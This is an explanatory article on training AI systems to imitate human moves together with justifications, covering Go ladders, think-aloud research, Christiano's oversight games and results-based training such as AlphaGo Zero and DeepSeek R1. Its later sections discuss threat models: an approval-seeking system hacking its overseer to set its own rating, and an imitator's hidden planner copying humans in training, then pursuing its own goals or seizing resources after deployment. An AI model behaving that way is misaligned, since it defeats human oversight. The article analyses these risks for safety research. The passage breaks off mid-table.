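# Training AI systems to imitate human reasoning: learning justifications together with actions

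## What it means to imitate actions together with their reasons

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a task from records of someone doing it. These records usually contain only the situations and the actions taken. Imitation with justifications adds the reason the demonstrator gives for each action, and the system learns to reproduce that too. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the idea in *Imitation and justification*, an article on the explanatory-essay site Arbital, using the board game Go as the example.

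Many AI systems are trained by ordinary imitation, without reasons. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy human translators, and transcription systems copy human transcribers. Training a language model to predict the next word of human text is also imitation.

### Copying the moves alone

Move-only imitation, or behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict an expert's action from the situation, using recorded examples of both. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it as the most widely used form of imitation from a fixed set of recordings. The learner gets no score for outcomes, and the "expert" may be a mediocre player.

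Let x be the position, m the move the human made, and p(m | x) the probability that the imitator, the system in training, gives to that move. Training usually minimises the log loss, averaged over all recorded positions:

loss = −ln p(m | x)

Suppose the imitator gives the human's actual move a probability of 0.5 in one position, 0.25 in another and 0.05 in a third. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 3.00, with an average of 1.69. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 5.4, which means the imitator is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.4 equally likely moves. Most of the loss comes from the third position, where it gave the human's move a probability of only 0.05.

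The loss cannot fall to zero because people's choices vary. *Maia-2* (2024), which presents a model that predicts human chess moves, notes that even the same player will not always choose the same move in the same position. If a player picks one move 70% of the time and another 30%, no model can predict the move correctly more than 70% of the time, and the average loss cannot fall below 0.61.

Move-only imitation already works well within those limits. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested the chess model Maia-3 on 1.56 million decisions by strong online players, and it predicted the exact move 62% of the time. KataGo, a Go program, has a comparable network for predicting human moves. Giving Maia-3 the results of a chess engine's search raised its accuracy on the very best players' blitz games from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson takes this to mean that these players calculate, and that a network trained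 on their moves had not learned to do so.

To play, the imitator samples a move from its predicted distribution. In training, it usually predicts each step from the demonstrator's correct earlier steps, a method called teacher forcing. In play, it continues from its own earlier steps, and its mistakes lead it into positions the demonstrator never reached, where it makes more mistakes. Older analyses allowed the resulting shortfall in performance to grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster and colleagues proved that with the log loss it grows only linearly, provided the expert is deterministic and the imitator uses the same learned parameters at every step.

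### What a record of moves leaves out

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which is removed from the board when it has no empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points, and dead if its owner cannot save it. Players often leave dead stones on the board until the end of the game because neither side gains by playing there, so the only sign of a group's death in the game record may be that both players stop making moves there.

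In Go, a ladder is a chase in which the attacker repeatedly leaves a group one empty point from capture. Each time, the defender extends to gain another point, and the attacker closes in again from the other side. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they hit the edge and the defender runs out of room. But if a stone of the defender's colour, called a ladder breaker, is close enough to the path, the fleeing group connects to it and escapes, leaving the attacker with a string of weak stones. Following a ladder to its end can mean looking fifty or more moves ahead, but even amateurs can do it because nearly every move is forced.

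Go players rarely play out a ladder, because both can see how the chase would end. According to an encyclopaedia article that Fairbairn (2021) posted in the forum thread *Broken ladder games*, almost every game involves a ladder in some way, yet "very, very few are played out".

The Australian Go Association's *Advanced Ladder tactics* (2023) gives an example from a 2012 professional game between Xie Yimin, playing White, and Okuda Aya. White has caught a black stone in a ladder in the lower right. Black can then break the ladder by playing at D14, eleven lines to the left of and eleven lines above the white stone that began the fight. White has to capture the caught stone at once, and Black uses the free turn to attack White in the upper left.

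The record of those moves would contain a black stone on the left, a white move in the lower right, and another black stone on the left, but no ladder. Without the connection to the ladder, White's reply looks like an odd decision to ignore a threat and tidy up a distant corner. A system that has not learned that connection might well give the reply a probability of 0.05, like the high-loss third position in the earlier example. A system that tracked the ladder might give it 0.8. The loss on that position would then drop from 3.00 to 0.22, and the perplexity over all three positions from 5.4 to 2.2.

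A commentator could close the gap by saying "D14 breaks the ladder." The remark gives the result of a long calculation and indicates which of the many possible calculations mattered. It adds no new fact about the board, since everything in it follows from the stones and the rules.

### Three ways to attach the reason

A justification, j, is a reason of this kind, recorded alongside the move and used as training data. Each example now has three parts, x, m and j, and the imitator has to learn the joint probability p(m, j | x). Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

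p(m, j | x) = p(j | x) · p(m | x, j)

p(m, j | x) = p(m | x) · p(j | x, m)

The top line shows reason-first order, in which the system writes a justification based on the position, then picks a move based on both. The bottom line shows move-first order, in which the system picks the move, then writes a justification for it. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, compared the two orders for language tasks, calling them explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain.

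The two products are mathematically equal, but the systems they describe behave differently because later output cannot affect earlier output. Suppose that after D14 a reason-first imitator writes the justification "the ladder is broken" with probability 0.7. It then captures with probability 0.95 if it wrote that and 0.05 if it wrote something else, so it captures 68% of the time overall. If the remark about the ladder is replaced with a different one before the imitator moves, the probability of capture falls to 0.05. A move-first imitator can produce the same pairs of moves and reasons with exactly the same frequencies, but editing its justification doesn't change the move, because it chose the move first.

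In a third arrangement, one network produces the move and the justification as separate outputs from shared internal processing, in effect p(m | x) · p(j | x). *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction* (2021) describes a model of this type, in which a label predictor and an explanation generator are trained together. Neither output is conditioned on the other, so the justification may not fit the move. With the numbers above, independent sampling would pair a capture with an unrelated reason about 20% of the time (0.68 × 0.3), compared with only 1.5% in the true joint distribution.

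Only reason-first order lets the move depend on the stated reason, and even then the network may learn to ignore the justification, because it still has the position as input. In the other two arrangements, justifications can improve the moves only during training, when learning to produce them changes internal processing that the move also uses. *Reason2Decide* (2025), for example, first trains a model to write explanations alone, then trains it on both prediction and explanation with a weighted sum of the two losses. The weights settle at 0.7 for prediction and 0.3 for explanation. Because the explanation takes the label as input, this is move-first order with shared parameters. If the predictor and explainer share no parameters, learning to produce justifications can't improve the moves. *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (2020) distinguishes such after-the-fact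 explainers from designs in which the rationale is part of the model that decides.

Reason-first order can reduce accuracy, and teacher forcing accounts for part of the loss. Jang and Lukasiewicz trained versions of one mid-sized language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, using a dataset with human-written explanations. The reason-first version reached 89.2% accuracy when its predictor was trained on the human explanations, and 90.3% when it was trained on explanations the model generated itself, the kind it receives in use. The move-first version reached 90.8%. With only a tenth of the explanations available, the reason-first version dropped to 83.9%, while the move-first version's accuracy stayed the same because its predictor never needed explanations. Models can do this task well without explaining anything, so the comparison shows more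 about the drawbacks of reason-first order than about its possible benefits.

A justification is faithful if it states considerations on which the system's action actually depended. One written in move-first order can be true of the position without being faithful. A justification is learnable if the imitator can reproduce it accurately with the inputs, capacity and data it has. Jang and Lukasiewicz's results also illustrate learnability. A model that read only the explanations recovered the right label 97.9% of the time when humans had written them, and 88.3% of the time when they came from the reason-first model. The human explanations contained nearly everything needed to recover the label, but the imitator could not fully reproduce them.

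Imitation is easy to confuse with results-based training and with chain of thought. Results-based training is reinforcement learning that rewards the outcome, not resemblance to a human. In the lecture notes *AlphaGo*, for example, the reward is 0 until the game of Go ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A chain of thought is the working a language model writes before its answer. The reasons come first, but the model may have learned to write them from human examples, from results-based training, or from both. Imitation also doesn't have to use the log loss. In another version, an evaluator, which can be a person or a model, tries to tell the human's output from the imitator's, and the imitator is trained to make the evaluator fail.

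### Thinking aloud

Psychologists recorded people's reasons along with their moves long before anyone trained neural networks on them. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot gave chess players positions from unfamiliar games and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. *The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994) traces the technique back to introspection, in which trained observers reported on their own thoughts. Thinking aloud instead treated the spoken words as data that anyone could inspect. An architect's finished drawing would show only the final choice, but thinking aloud also records the reasoning. The book gives the example of an architect designing a playground who considers a water tap, wonders what would be more fun, worries about the mess in winter and ends up with a water tub.

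Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, gave the method a theory, which holds that people can report what they are attending to at the time but have to guess at much of the rest. The accuracy of such reports is disputed. Ericsson and Simon also distinguished thinking aloud from explaining oneself to somebody else, a difference that matters for anyone gathering justifications. People who think aloud voice their thoughts as they come, in fragments, and Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, found no evidence that this alters the sequence of thoughts. Explaining oneself does alter it, and mostly improves performance. "D14 breaks the ladder" is an explanation in this sense, so a player who has to supply one for every move may play somewhat differently from, and probably better than, one who plays in silence.

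In the 1980s, builders of expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, began using records of specialists thinking aloud because specialists left so much out in interviews. An engineer still had to read the transcript and write the rules. In *Think Aloud Imitation Learning*, Orseau (2006) proposed that the machine learn directly from the speech.

Watching a teacher makes learning easier because the learner sees the intermediate steps, but some tasks depend on states inside the teacher's head that the teacher's actions do not reveal. Orseau's example is counting. A teacher might watch symbols go by and raise a hand at the fifth. The learner sees nothing happen for four steps, then sees the hand go up, and has to discover unaided that this depends on something that began four steps earlier. Orseau argued that for such tasks, imitating an agent that has already mastered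 the problem is as hard as learning it without a teacher.

Suppose the teacher now counts out loud. After saying "two", the teacher sees a new symbol and says "three"; after saying "five", the teacher raises a hand. Each step depends only on the previous word and the current symbol, so one long dependency becomes several short ones, and the learner can copy each step. To rule out hidden memory, Orseau built agents without any internal loop for carrying information forward in time. They could remember only by hearing what they had just said. With practice, an agent could predict the sound of its own words and skip saying them, which gave it a kind of inner speech.

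Orseau's two-page paper reported that imitation of such tasks became very easy, but gave no figures. Orseau's follow-up, *Learning to Count by Think Aloud Imitation*, tested the idea on a benchmark counting task and reported very fast learning and accurate generalisation, with no built-in bias towards counting.

The solution is complete only because Orseau built a teacher whose sole memory is its own speech. Such an agent cannot act on a count it has not spoken, so its words are guaranteed to be faithful. A human teacher has other memory, and Ericsson and Simon themselves call think-aloud records relatively incomplete. Go also differs from counting in that the counter's hidden state is a memory of past symbols, whereas a Go player's ladder can be worked out from the stones on the board. A learner with enough examples or enough calculation might therefore find the ladder without help.

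Interest in the idea has returned with newer models. Like Orseau, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, complain that current imitation methods do poorly on human behaviour that depends on more than the present situation. They also argue, as Orseau did not, that users cannot steer a system after training if it has learned only to copy actions.

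## The case for teaching reasons as well as moves

Christiano wrote *Imitation and justification* for *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a series of essays on designing safe and efficient AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, supported the blog with a grant. The essay probably dates from early 2016, because Christiano dated a companion piece, *How common is imitation?*, 4 February 2016. The essay sets out a proposal and reports no experiments, so the benefits it lists are predictions.

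### The procedure

In the Arbital essay's procedure, a human gives a justification with each move, such as that a group is dead or that a stone is a ladder breaker. The imitator trains on the moves and justifications together until it can reproduce both. To play, it produces both, discards the justification and plays the move.

Christiano writes "move+justification" without saying which comes first. Only in reason-first order could the discarded text have influenced the move.

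Christiano adds that the justifications might need adjusting to be learnable. The essay doesn't explain how, but another of Christiano's essays, *Mimicry and meeting halfway* on Arbital, describes a game in which the human does some of the adjusting. A human called Hugh and an AI system called Arthur both attempt a task, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses who produced which output. Hugh and Arthur each try to pass for the other, but Hugh must always complete the task, so he looks for ways of doing it that Arthur can also manage.

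In Go, a professional might at first call a group "heavy", meaning that it is a burden to defend. If the imitator never learns to use the word correctly, correct use of it shows which explanation came from the human. The professional might then switch to a more concrete explanation, such as "White has no room to enclose two separate empty points here."

The game fails if Hugh and Arthur have no method in common. In Christiano's example, Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, so neither can move in a way the other could copy. Hugh also has to understand what Eva bases its judgements on. Christiano suggests that Eva could give fine-grained feedback, explain its judgements, or be a model transparent enough for Hugh to inspect.

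### What the reasons should add

Christiano expected imitators to learn faster from justifications, mainly because a justification reveals structure that the moves don't show, such as a ladder in Go that nobody plays out. He compared this with how people learn most new tasks, where commentary from teachers is essential.

The comparison with people slightly overstates the case. A student who is told that D14 breaks a ladder already knows English and can picture a chase, while a network trained from scratch on Go records has to learn what "ladder" refers to from the same data. A language model trained on Go books is closer to the student's position.

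Justifications should also make mistakes easier to find. Suppose an imitator plays cautiously for the last hundred moves of a game and loses by fifteen points. From the moves alone, a trainer can't tell whether it overlooked a better attack, misjudged the value of several small moves or learned from cautious players. If its justifications repeatedly describe White's corner group as dead when it is alive, the imitator probably played cautiously because it counted the corner as its own territory and calculated that it was ahead. The trainer can then add examples of similar corners. Mistaking a live group for a dead one is Christiano's own example of an error that a justification could expose.

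For this to work, someone has to read the justifications before the system discards them, and the justifications have to reflect the real reasons for its moves. If the imitator chose its cautious moves for some other reason and added a standard remark about the corner afterwards, the trainer would fix the wrong thing. Researchers later tried to diagnose and correct an agent using its stated thoughts in Thought Cloning, which trains agents to reproduce thoughts as well as actions.

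If the imitator is trained to fool an evaluator, access to the reasons also helps the evaluator, which can then give the imitator better feedback. Christiano thought this would speed up learning and make blatantly inhuman behaviour less likely. This benefit doesn't arise if the imitator is trained to minimise the log loss instead.

As a made-up example, suppose an evaluator who sees only moves finds 2% of the human's moves and 2% of the imitator's baffling. A baffling move is then no evidence of who made it, so the imitator can keep making such moves without penalty. Now suppose both players give reasons, and the human's reasons reduce their share of baffling moves to 0.1%, while the imitator's share stays at 2%. If the evaluator sees equal numbers of moves from each, a baffling move now comes from the imitator about 95% of the time (2 ÷ 2.1), and the evaluator can safely mark it down.

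Christiano had in mind complex actions that serve none of the goals a human would claim to pursue. For example, an AI system managing a company's accounts might move money through several new accounts, and an evaluator who saw only the transfers might take them for expert work. If the system also has to explain the transfers and offers no reason that an accountant would give, the evaluator can give it a low score. Requiring explanations protects less against a system that has learned to attach ordinary reasons to strange actions, because the evaluator must then be able to check whether the reason fits the action.

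### Human demonstrations during use

The proposal doesn't need a separate training phase. In the Arbital essay, the system has a small probability of outputting its move and justification without acting on them. When this happens, a human supplies a move and justification for the same situation, and an evaluator tries to tell the two apart. Training pushes the system to make the evaluator's task as hard as possible. Christiano calls this type of arrangement counterfactual oversight because the system chooses its action according to what would happen if a human stepped in, even though usually none does.

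In the procedure described in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the whole system pauses before Arthur's action takes effect. Hugh studies the situation without seeing what Arthur chose, and may question Eva and consult other AI assistants. Hugh's answer has to reflect what Hugh wants done and have a good chance of passing for Arthur's. Eva sees both answers and guesses which is which. If Eva is right, Eva receives 1 and Arthur receives −1; if Eva is wrong, the payoffs are reversed.

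If Eva guesses correctly with probability q, Arthur's expected payoff is:

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−1) = 1 − 2q

Arthur averages −0.8 when Eva is right 90% of the time, and 0 when Eva can do no better than toss a coin. The formula doesn't include the result of the game of Go, so Arthur gains nothing by winning, except where losing would reveal that Arthur is not Hugh.

The human effort can be small. If the system checks one move in a hundred and makes about 120 moves in a game, it consults the human roughly once a game. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* also allows an adversarial system to trigger checks when it detects a possible mistake, which would direct more of the human's time to difficult positions.

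These demonstrations have an advantage over a fixed set of recordings because they include positions the imitator reached through its own mistakes. However, collecting them requires a system that can pause while someone thinks, which is possible for a Go program but not for a car on a motorway.

### Alice and Bob

Christiano had already suggested that AI systems could gather training data through argument. One system proposes an action and justifies it, and a reviewer looks for the parts of the action and justification that are most likely to be wrong. A human then decides whether those parts are wrong, and so spends their limited time on the most likely errors.

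Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration* describes a similar arrangement, with very clever employees standing in for AI systems. Team A tries to propose an idea that the employer will think is good, and team B tries to convince the employer that it isn't. Christiano recognised that team B would have a motive to use any trick, including emotional appeals, threats and claims of serious flaws too subtle to explain. One of his remedies was to call some arguments a tie, so that the employer drops the idea but doesn't reward team B.

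*Imitation and justification* describes a game in which an AI system called Alice proposes an action and justifies it, another called Bob criticises the justification, and the two argue informally. Nobody judges who won, and players get no reward for persuasion. In some rounds a human plays Alice or Bob against an AI opponent. An evaluator reads the entire transcript and predicts which players, if any, were human. Each AI player tries to behave as a human would in the same role.

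Suppose Alice proposes an attack in the centre, arguing that White's corner group is dead, and Bob names a point where White can play to save it. A strong human would answer him, or admit the oversight and reconsider. If Alice only repeats that the group is dead, the evaluator has good evidence that Alice is a machine, even if the attacking move looked normal.

Winning can still matter indirectly. If human players always win their arguments, the evaluator can learn to treat winning as a sign of a human player, so the AI players have to win too. Christiano considered this a way for imitation to include the goal of winning. Imitation also limits that goal, since an Alice that won through arguments no person would make would be easy to identify as an AI.

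Two years later, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a competitive version in *AI safety via debate*. In this zero-sum game, two agents take turns making short statements, and a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. In an example from OpenAI, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which is much easier to judge than the original question. Debate is meant to train systems to behave well on questions far beyond the judge's own abilities. The imitation game is more modest, because its Alice and Bob learn to match the people who play their parts.

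In normal operation, this move-first design stops the game as soon as Alice proposes a move, so Alice doesn't write a justification and Bob does nothing. The arguments are used in training, where Alice's score drops if a move leads to an argument that no human would have. Stopping at the move gives up one of the benefits that Christiano claimed for justifications, because a user who wants to know whether Alice thinks the corner group is dead has to let the game continue past the move.

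### Why imitate people instead of seeking their approval?

Christiano's main alternative was to train AI systems for human approval. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an AI agent called Arthur estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to demonstrate anything, which helps when he can recognise a good action but couldn't have produced it.

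Choosing the action with the highest rating is dangerous. Arbital's *In defense of maximization* points out that approval is only a stand-in for good consequences, and that the two are most likely to diverge at the extremes. Hugh might give the highest rating to an action he misunderstands, or to one presented with an argument that exploits a weakness in his reasoning. In the most extreme case, merely viewing the proposed action could compromise Hugh's computer and let the system set its own rating. Writers on AI safety call it perverse instantiation when a system satisfies its goal as stated but defeats the goal's purpose.

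Suppose Arthur is choosing among a thousand actions. The best honest one would get a rating of 0.90, and one misleading action would get 0.99. An approval-seeking system picks the misleading action every time. An imitator chooses it with the same probability as Hugh, which is close to zero if Hugh would never think of it or never do it. This is why Christiano thought imitation with justifications kept most of the advantages of approval with "minimal risk of perverse instantiation".

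Explanations don't by themselves make it safe to rely on human approval of an AI system's actions. Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control* considers judging an action by a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. The AI systems would try to make these explanations as compelling as possible, and it isn't clear that a person could reliably tell good actions from bad ones. Christiano proposed testing this with human experts who have no stake in the truth and a judge who knows little about their subject. Sessions would last perhaps two to eight hours, and the experimenters would compare the judge's answers with those the experts would have given. A system trained by imitation instead tries to write the explanation a human would have written, so extra persuasiveness counts against the system if it makes the explanation look inhuman.

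An example in *Approval directed agents* suggests that approval is better than imitation in some situations. Arthur, who has to decide whether to drive across a bridge, thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses and accepts the risk. Hugh can prevent this by rating a disastrous crossing very low and excessive caution only slightly low. An imitator that lacks Hugh's knowledge but predicts accurately will cross 99% of the time, because Hugh crosses whenever the bridge is sound. Hugh can't correct this through demonstrations, because they show what Hugh would do but not how bad a mistake would be.

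Christiano only mildly preferred imitation. He suspected that practical approval-seeking systems would avoid serious trouble, partly because people would rate actions rather than outcomes, which leaves less room for unwelcome surprises. Other AI systems could also help the overseer spot misunderstandings, and slightly weaker ones could fix faults in the rating process beforehand. Christiano said the key challenge for imitation is that copying a human may be harder than doing the task.

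### Could an imitator develop its own aims?

*Imitation-based agent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an AI system whose central loop outputs whatever a reference human would most likely do. Part of the attraction is that such a system might lack the undesirable behaviour that comes from pursuing goals. Christiano was similarly unworried about scaling up imitation. He thought the difficulty was that it might simply stop working, and developers would then replace it or add other methods.

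The AI researcher David Krueger was less confident. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), Krueger argues that because human decisions involve planning, a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn to approximate human planning in order to predict them. Krueger doesn't expect it to learn exactly the right process, and a slightly wrong planner could be dangerous. For example, it might drop the limit on how far ahead the human plans, or on how much of something the human wants. A planner without those limits is likely to find money, control and freedom from interference useful for almost any goal.

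An AI trained to imitate an office manager who orders supplies a month or two ahead might learn the goal of keeping the office supplied, but not the limit on how far ahead to plan. Its orders could still match the manager's throughout training if there was never enough money or storage space to do anything else. With a bigger budget, it might start buying warehouses to store supplies for years ahead.

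Krueger was uncertain how much this mattered. Small errors in imitation may be relatively harmless, and developers could rule out planners by restricting the types of model they use. Humans may also act on information that the imitator doesn't have, in which case it could learn a solution very different from theirs.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025, in *AI Magazine*) replies to the extreme version of the worry, in which an imitator takes control of humanity and causes or allows its extinction. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had. An imitator that did both would be a terrible imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator should be a good one.

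Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument in a stronger form. "Achieve X optimally" is often simpler than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might adopt it for some situations, and achieving X optimally could mean seizing every available resource. They reply that the imitator has to fit all its data, and a model that acts like a human in most situations but optimally in a few is more complicated than one that always acts like a human. Developers also couldn't accidentally train on optimal actions alone, because people generally can't tell which actions are optimal.

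They also argue that the word "competence" covers two different things. One is very careful human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper. The other is planning that would go as far as taking over the world to make sure the paper succeeds. The two look nothing alike, and a planner of the second kind would be recognizable even in ordinary tasks.

This is convincing against a planner that would grab power at every opportunity, but less so against the imitator in the office, whose behaviour matches the manager's in every recorded situation. Cohen and Hutter consider that training might settle on an explanation that is close to the right one but wrong. They answer that machine learning selects explanations by how well they fit the data, so an advanced algorithm will probably make the small correction needed. But the data can correct a mistake only if it shows up in them. The absence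 of any human with total power creates the same problem, because no record exists of what a person would do with it.

Justifications could help by showing how far ahead a person is planning. A manager who says "this will last until March" when ordering supplies reveals a time limit that the orders alone might not. An imitator that has to reproduce the remark gets evidence of that limit, and an evaluator can mark down a justification that mentions supplies for the next century. None of this helps much if the imitator learns to write "until March" but chooses its orders on some other basis.

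A related worry is that a planner inside the imitator could copy humans during training to protect itself, then pursue its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter respond that during training, such a planner would be useful only for approving the output of the part that does the imitating. A component that approves everything could do the same job, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this is "not a knockdown argument" because it depends on the network's design, and it becomes more complicated if the planner and the imitating part share parameters.

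Cohen and Hutter's reassurance covers systems that only imitate. They think reinforcement learners that plan over long periods, and that developers train to be as competent as possible, pose a serious extinction risk. Today's leading language models combine imitation with reinforcement learning. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe these models as reinforcement learners trained to stay close to a purely predictive base model, and argue that staying close to such a model doesn't reliably prevent bad behaviour.

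## The case for learning from results instead of human reasons

Christiano saw resemblance to people as a safeguard. Others argue that it limits the system, and that when developers can check whether an answer is right or who won a game, they should reward the system for correct answers or wins and let it work out its own reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, makes this case for language models. Human-written reasoning is expensive to collect, carries human biases, and often leaves out the checking and second thoughts that went into the answer. A model that copies people's reasoning also can't do much better than those people, or find good methods that no person would use.

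Collecting human explanations can take more work than it seems. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions played by human experts. If a commentator spent thirty seconds explaining each move, the job would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the program as combining learning from human positions with reinforcement learning in games against itself. It also used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends most of its effort on moves that look promising or that it has hardly tried.

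According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), DeepMind gave AlphaGo specially designed input features for ladder captures and ladder escapes. AlphaGo's description of the board therefore included much of the information in a remark like "D14 breaks the ladder", and AlphaGo didn't have to infer it from human moves.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, had neither the human games nor the ladder features. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that its only input was the stones on the board and that it began with completely random play. In each position, a search guided by the network explored continuations, and the network then learned to predict both the search's choice and the eventual winner. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, give the training loss, which for one position x amounts to:

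loss = (v − z)² − Σ π(m) · ln p(m | x) + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the predicted result, z is the actual result, and π(m) is the share of the search's visits that went to move m. The last term discourages large values of the network's parameters, θ. The middle term is the log loss from move-only imitation, with the search in place of the human. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.2, but the search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 visits on that move. Training then pushes the probability towards 0.75. A better network makes the next search better, so the player being imitated keeps improving, unlike the players in a fixed collection of human games.

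According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours of training to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while the older program used 48 chips across many machines.

The 100–0 score exaggerates the benefit of discarding human games, because DeepMind changed other things too. AlphaGo Zero used a newer network design and one network instead of two, and *AI in Human-computer Gaming* credits both changes with making it stronger. An intermediate version called AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. Silver and Hassabis write that the versions before Zero started from human games, and their chart of Elo ratings puts the Lee Sedol version at roughly 3,700, Master at 4,800 and Zero at over 5,000. On this scale, a player with a 400-point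 lead should win about ten games in eleven. Most of the improvement therefore came while DeepMind still used human games, but AlphaGo Zero proved that a program could surpass every human player without them.

ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, provides better evidence that human skill limits what imitation can achieve. Facebook AI Research (2019) tracked how well the program predicted professionals' moves as it trained. Its accuracy levelled off before a tenth of the training was over, but its playing strength continued to rise.

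Learning from results can also produce human ideas without anyone supplying them. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that Go players study, and later played its own variations more often. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that the chess network learned the values of the pieces first and basic openings afterwards. Researchers found many human chess concepts inside the network, although it had trained on no human games.

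### Why ladders came late

Ladders were an exception. Beginners usually understand them early, but DeepMind noted that AlphaGo Zero learned them late. The ELF OpenGo paper from Facebook AI Research, quoted in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, says this happened "very late in training".

This fits Christiano's point that ladders are hard to learn from games in which nobody plays them out. AlphaGo Zero had an advantage over the imitator he described, because it could play a hopeless ladder to the end and lose, but it still took a long time to learn ladders.

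Facebook's program never fully mastered ladders. Its developers tested it on 100 ladder positions throughout training, and it still made mistakes near the end of a run of 20 million games. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulated continuations per move reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them.

Facebook AI Research suggests that the program learned ladders by brute force and needed more training for each extra length. Search doesn't make up for this, because it has to find a long series of correct moves. If the program picks the right move 95% of the time, it has a 21% chance of playing a thirty-move ladder without a mistake (0.95³⁰). A person who has had ladders explained can follow the diagonal across the board and look for a stone in the way.

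The same history also supports learning from results. Facebook's program beat four of the world's top thirty professionals by 20 games to 0, despite its trouble with ladders. Its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly in some of those games, which Tian and colleagues connected with weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals couldn't keep the advantage. If a program can be that strong when it has only partly learned a beginner's concept, explaining the concept to it may not win it many more games.

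Other programs trained this way did learn to recognise ladder breakers. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines Leela Zero, whose design is nearly identical to AlphaGo Zero's, using 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether a breaker was present. The network typically gave the move that continued the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The researchers then copied parts of the network's internal activity from one position to the other, and traced most of the difference to one of the 256 channels that carry information through the network.

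So a system can learn the concept from results, but researchers had to run experiments to find out how Leela Zero read a ladder. A justification might have explained it in a sentence.

Many Go programs, including KataGo, still use separate code to work out ladders. That suggests their developers found it useful to supply this information directly, though writing such code takes much less work than collecting human commentary. DeepMind's and Facebook's programs learned ladders late, but neither run included a version trained on explanations, so we can't tell how much time explanations would have saved.

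### Rewarding a language model for correct answers

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a language model that writes out its reasoning, unlike a Go network trained on results, which has no way to put its reasons into words. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text, and instructed it to write its reasoning before its answer. The training rewarded correct answers and the use of markers to separate the reasoning from the answer, but the reward did not depend on what the reasoning said.

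For each question, the model wrote sixteen attempts. If attempt i earned reward rᵢ, the training calculated its advantage as:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the sixteen rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Suppose all sixteen attempts use the markers properly and four have the right answer. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes everything in the four correct attempts, including the reasoning, more likely and everything in the other twelve less likely. If all sixteen are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

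On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer reasoning, trying alternatives and checking its work. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on, and its use rose sharply after about 8,000 of the 10,400 training steps. The reinforcement learning included no examples of such reasoning for the model to copy.

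### Why R1 added written examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore began training R1, the version meant for the public, with a few thousand written examples of reasoning. The company says its main motive was to improve the product, since users prefer reasoning that sounds like a person thinking in the first person. It also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

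R1-Zero, not people, produced the reasoning in these examples. DeepSeek kept attempts that were readable and had correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, which changed how the reasoning was expressed more than its substance. A language model then used those rewrites as a guide for rewriting more, and people checked the results.

DeepSeek then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on examples, and tested the model at each stage:

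| Stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Chinese maths olympiad 2024 (%) | Graduate-level science (%) | Programming contest rating | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 1444 | 46.6 |
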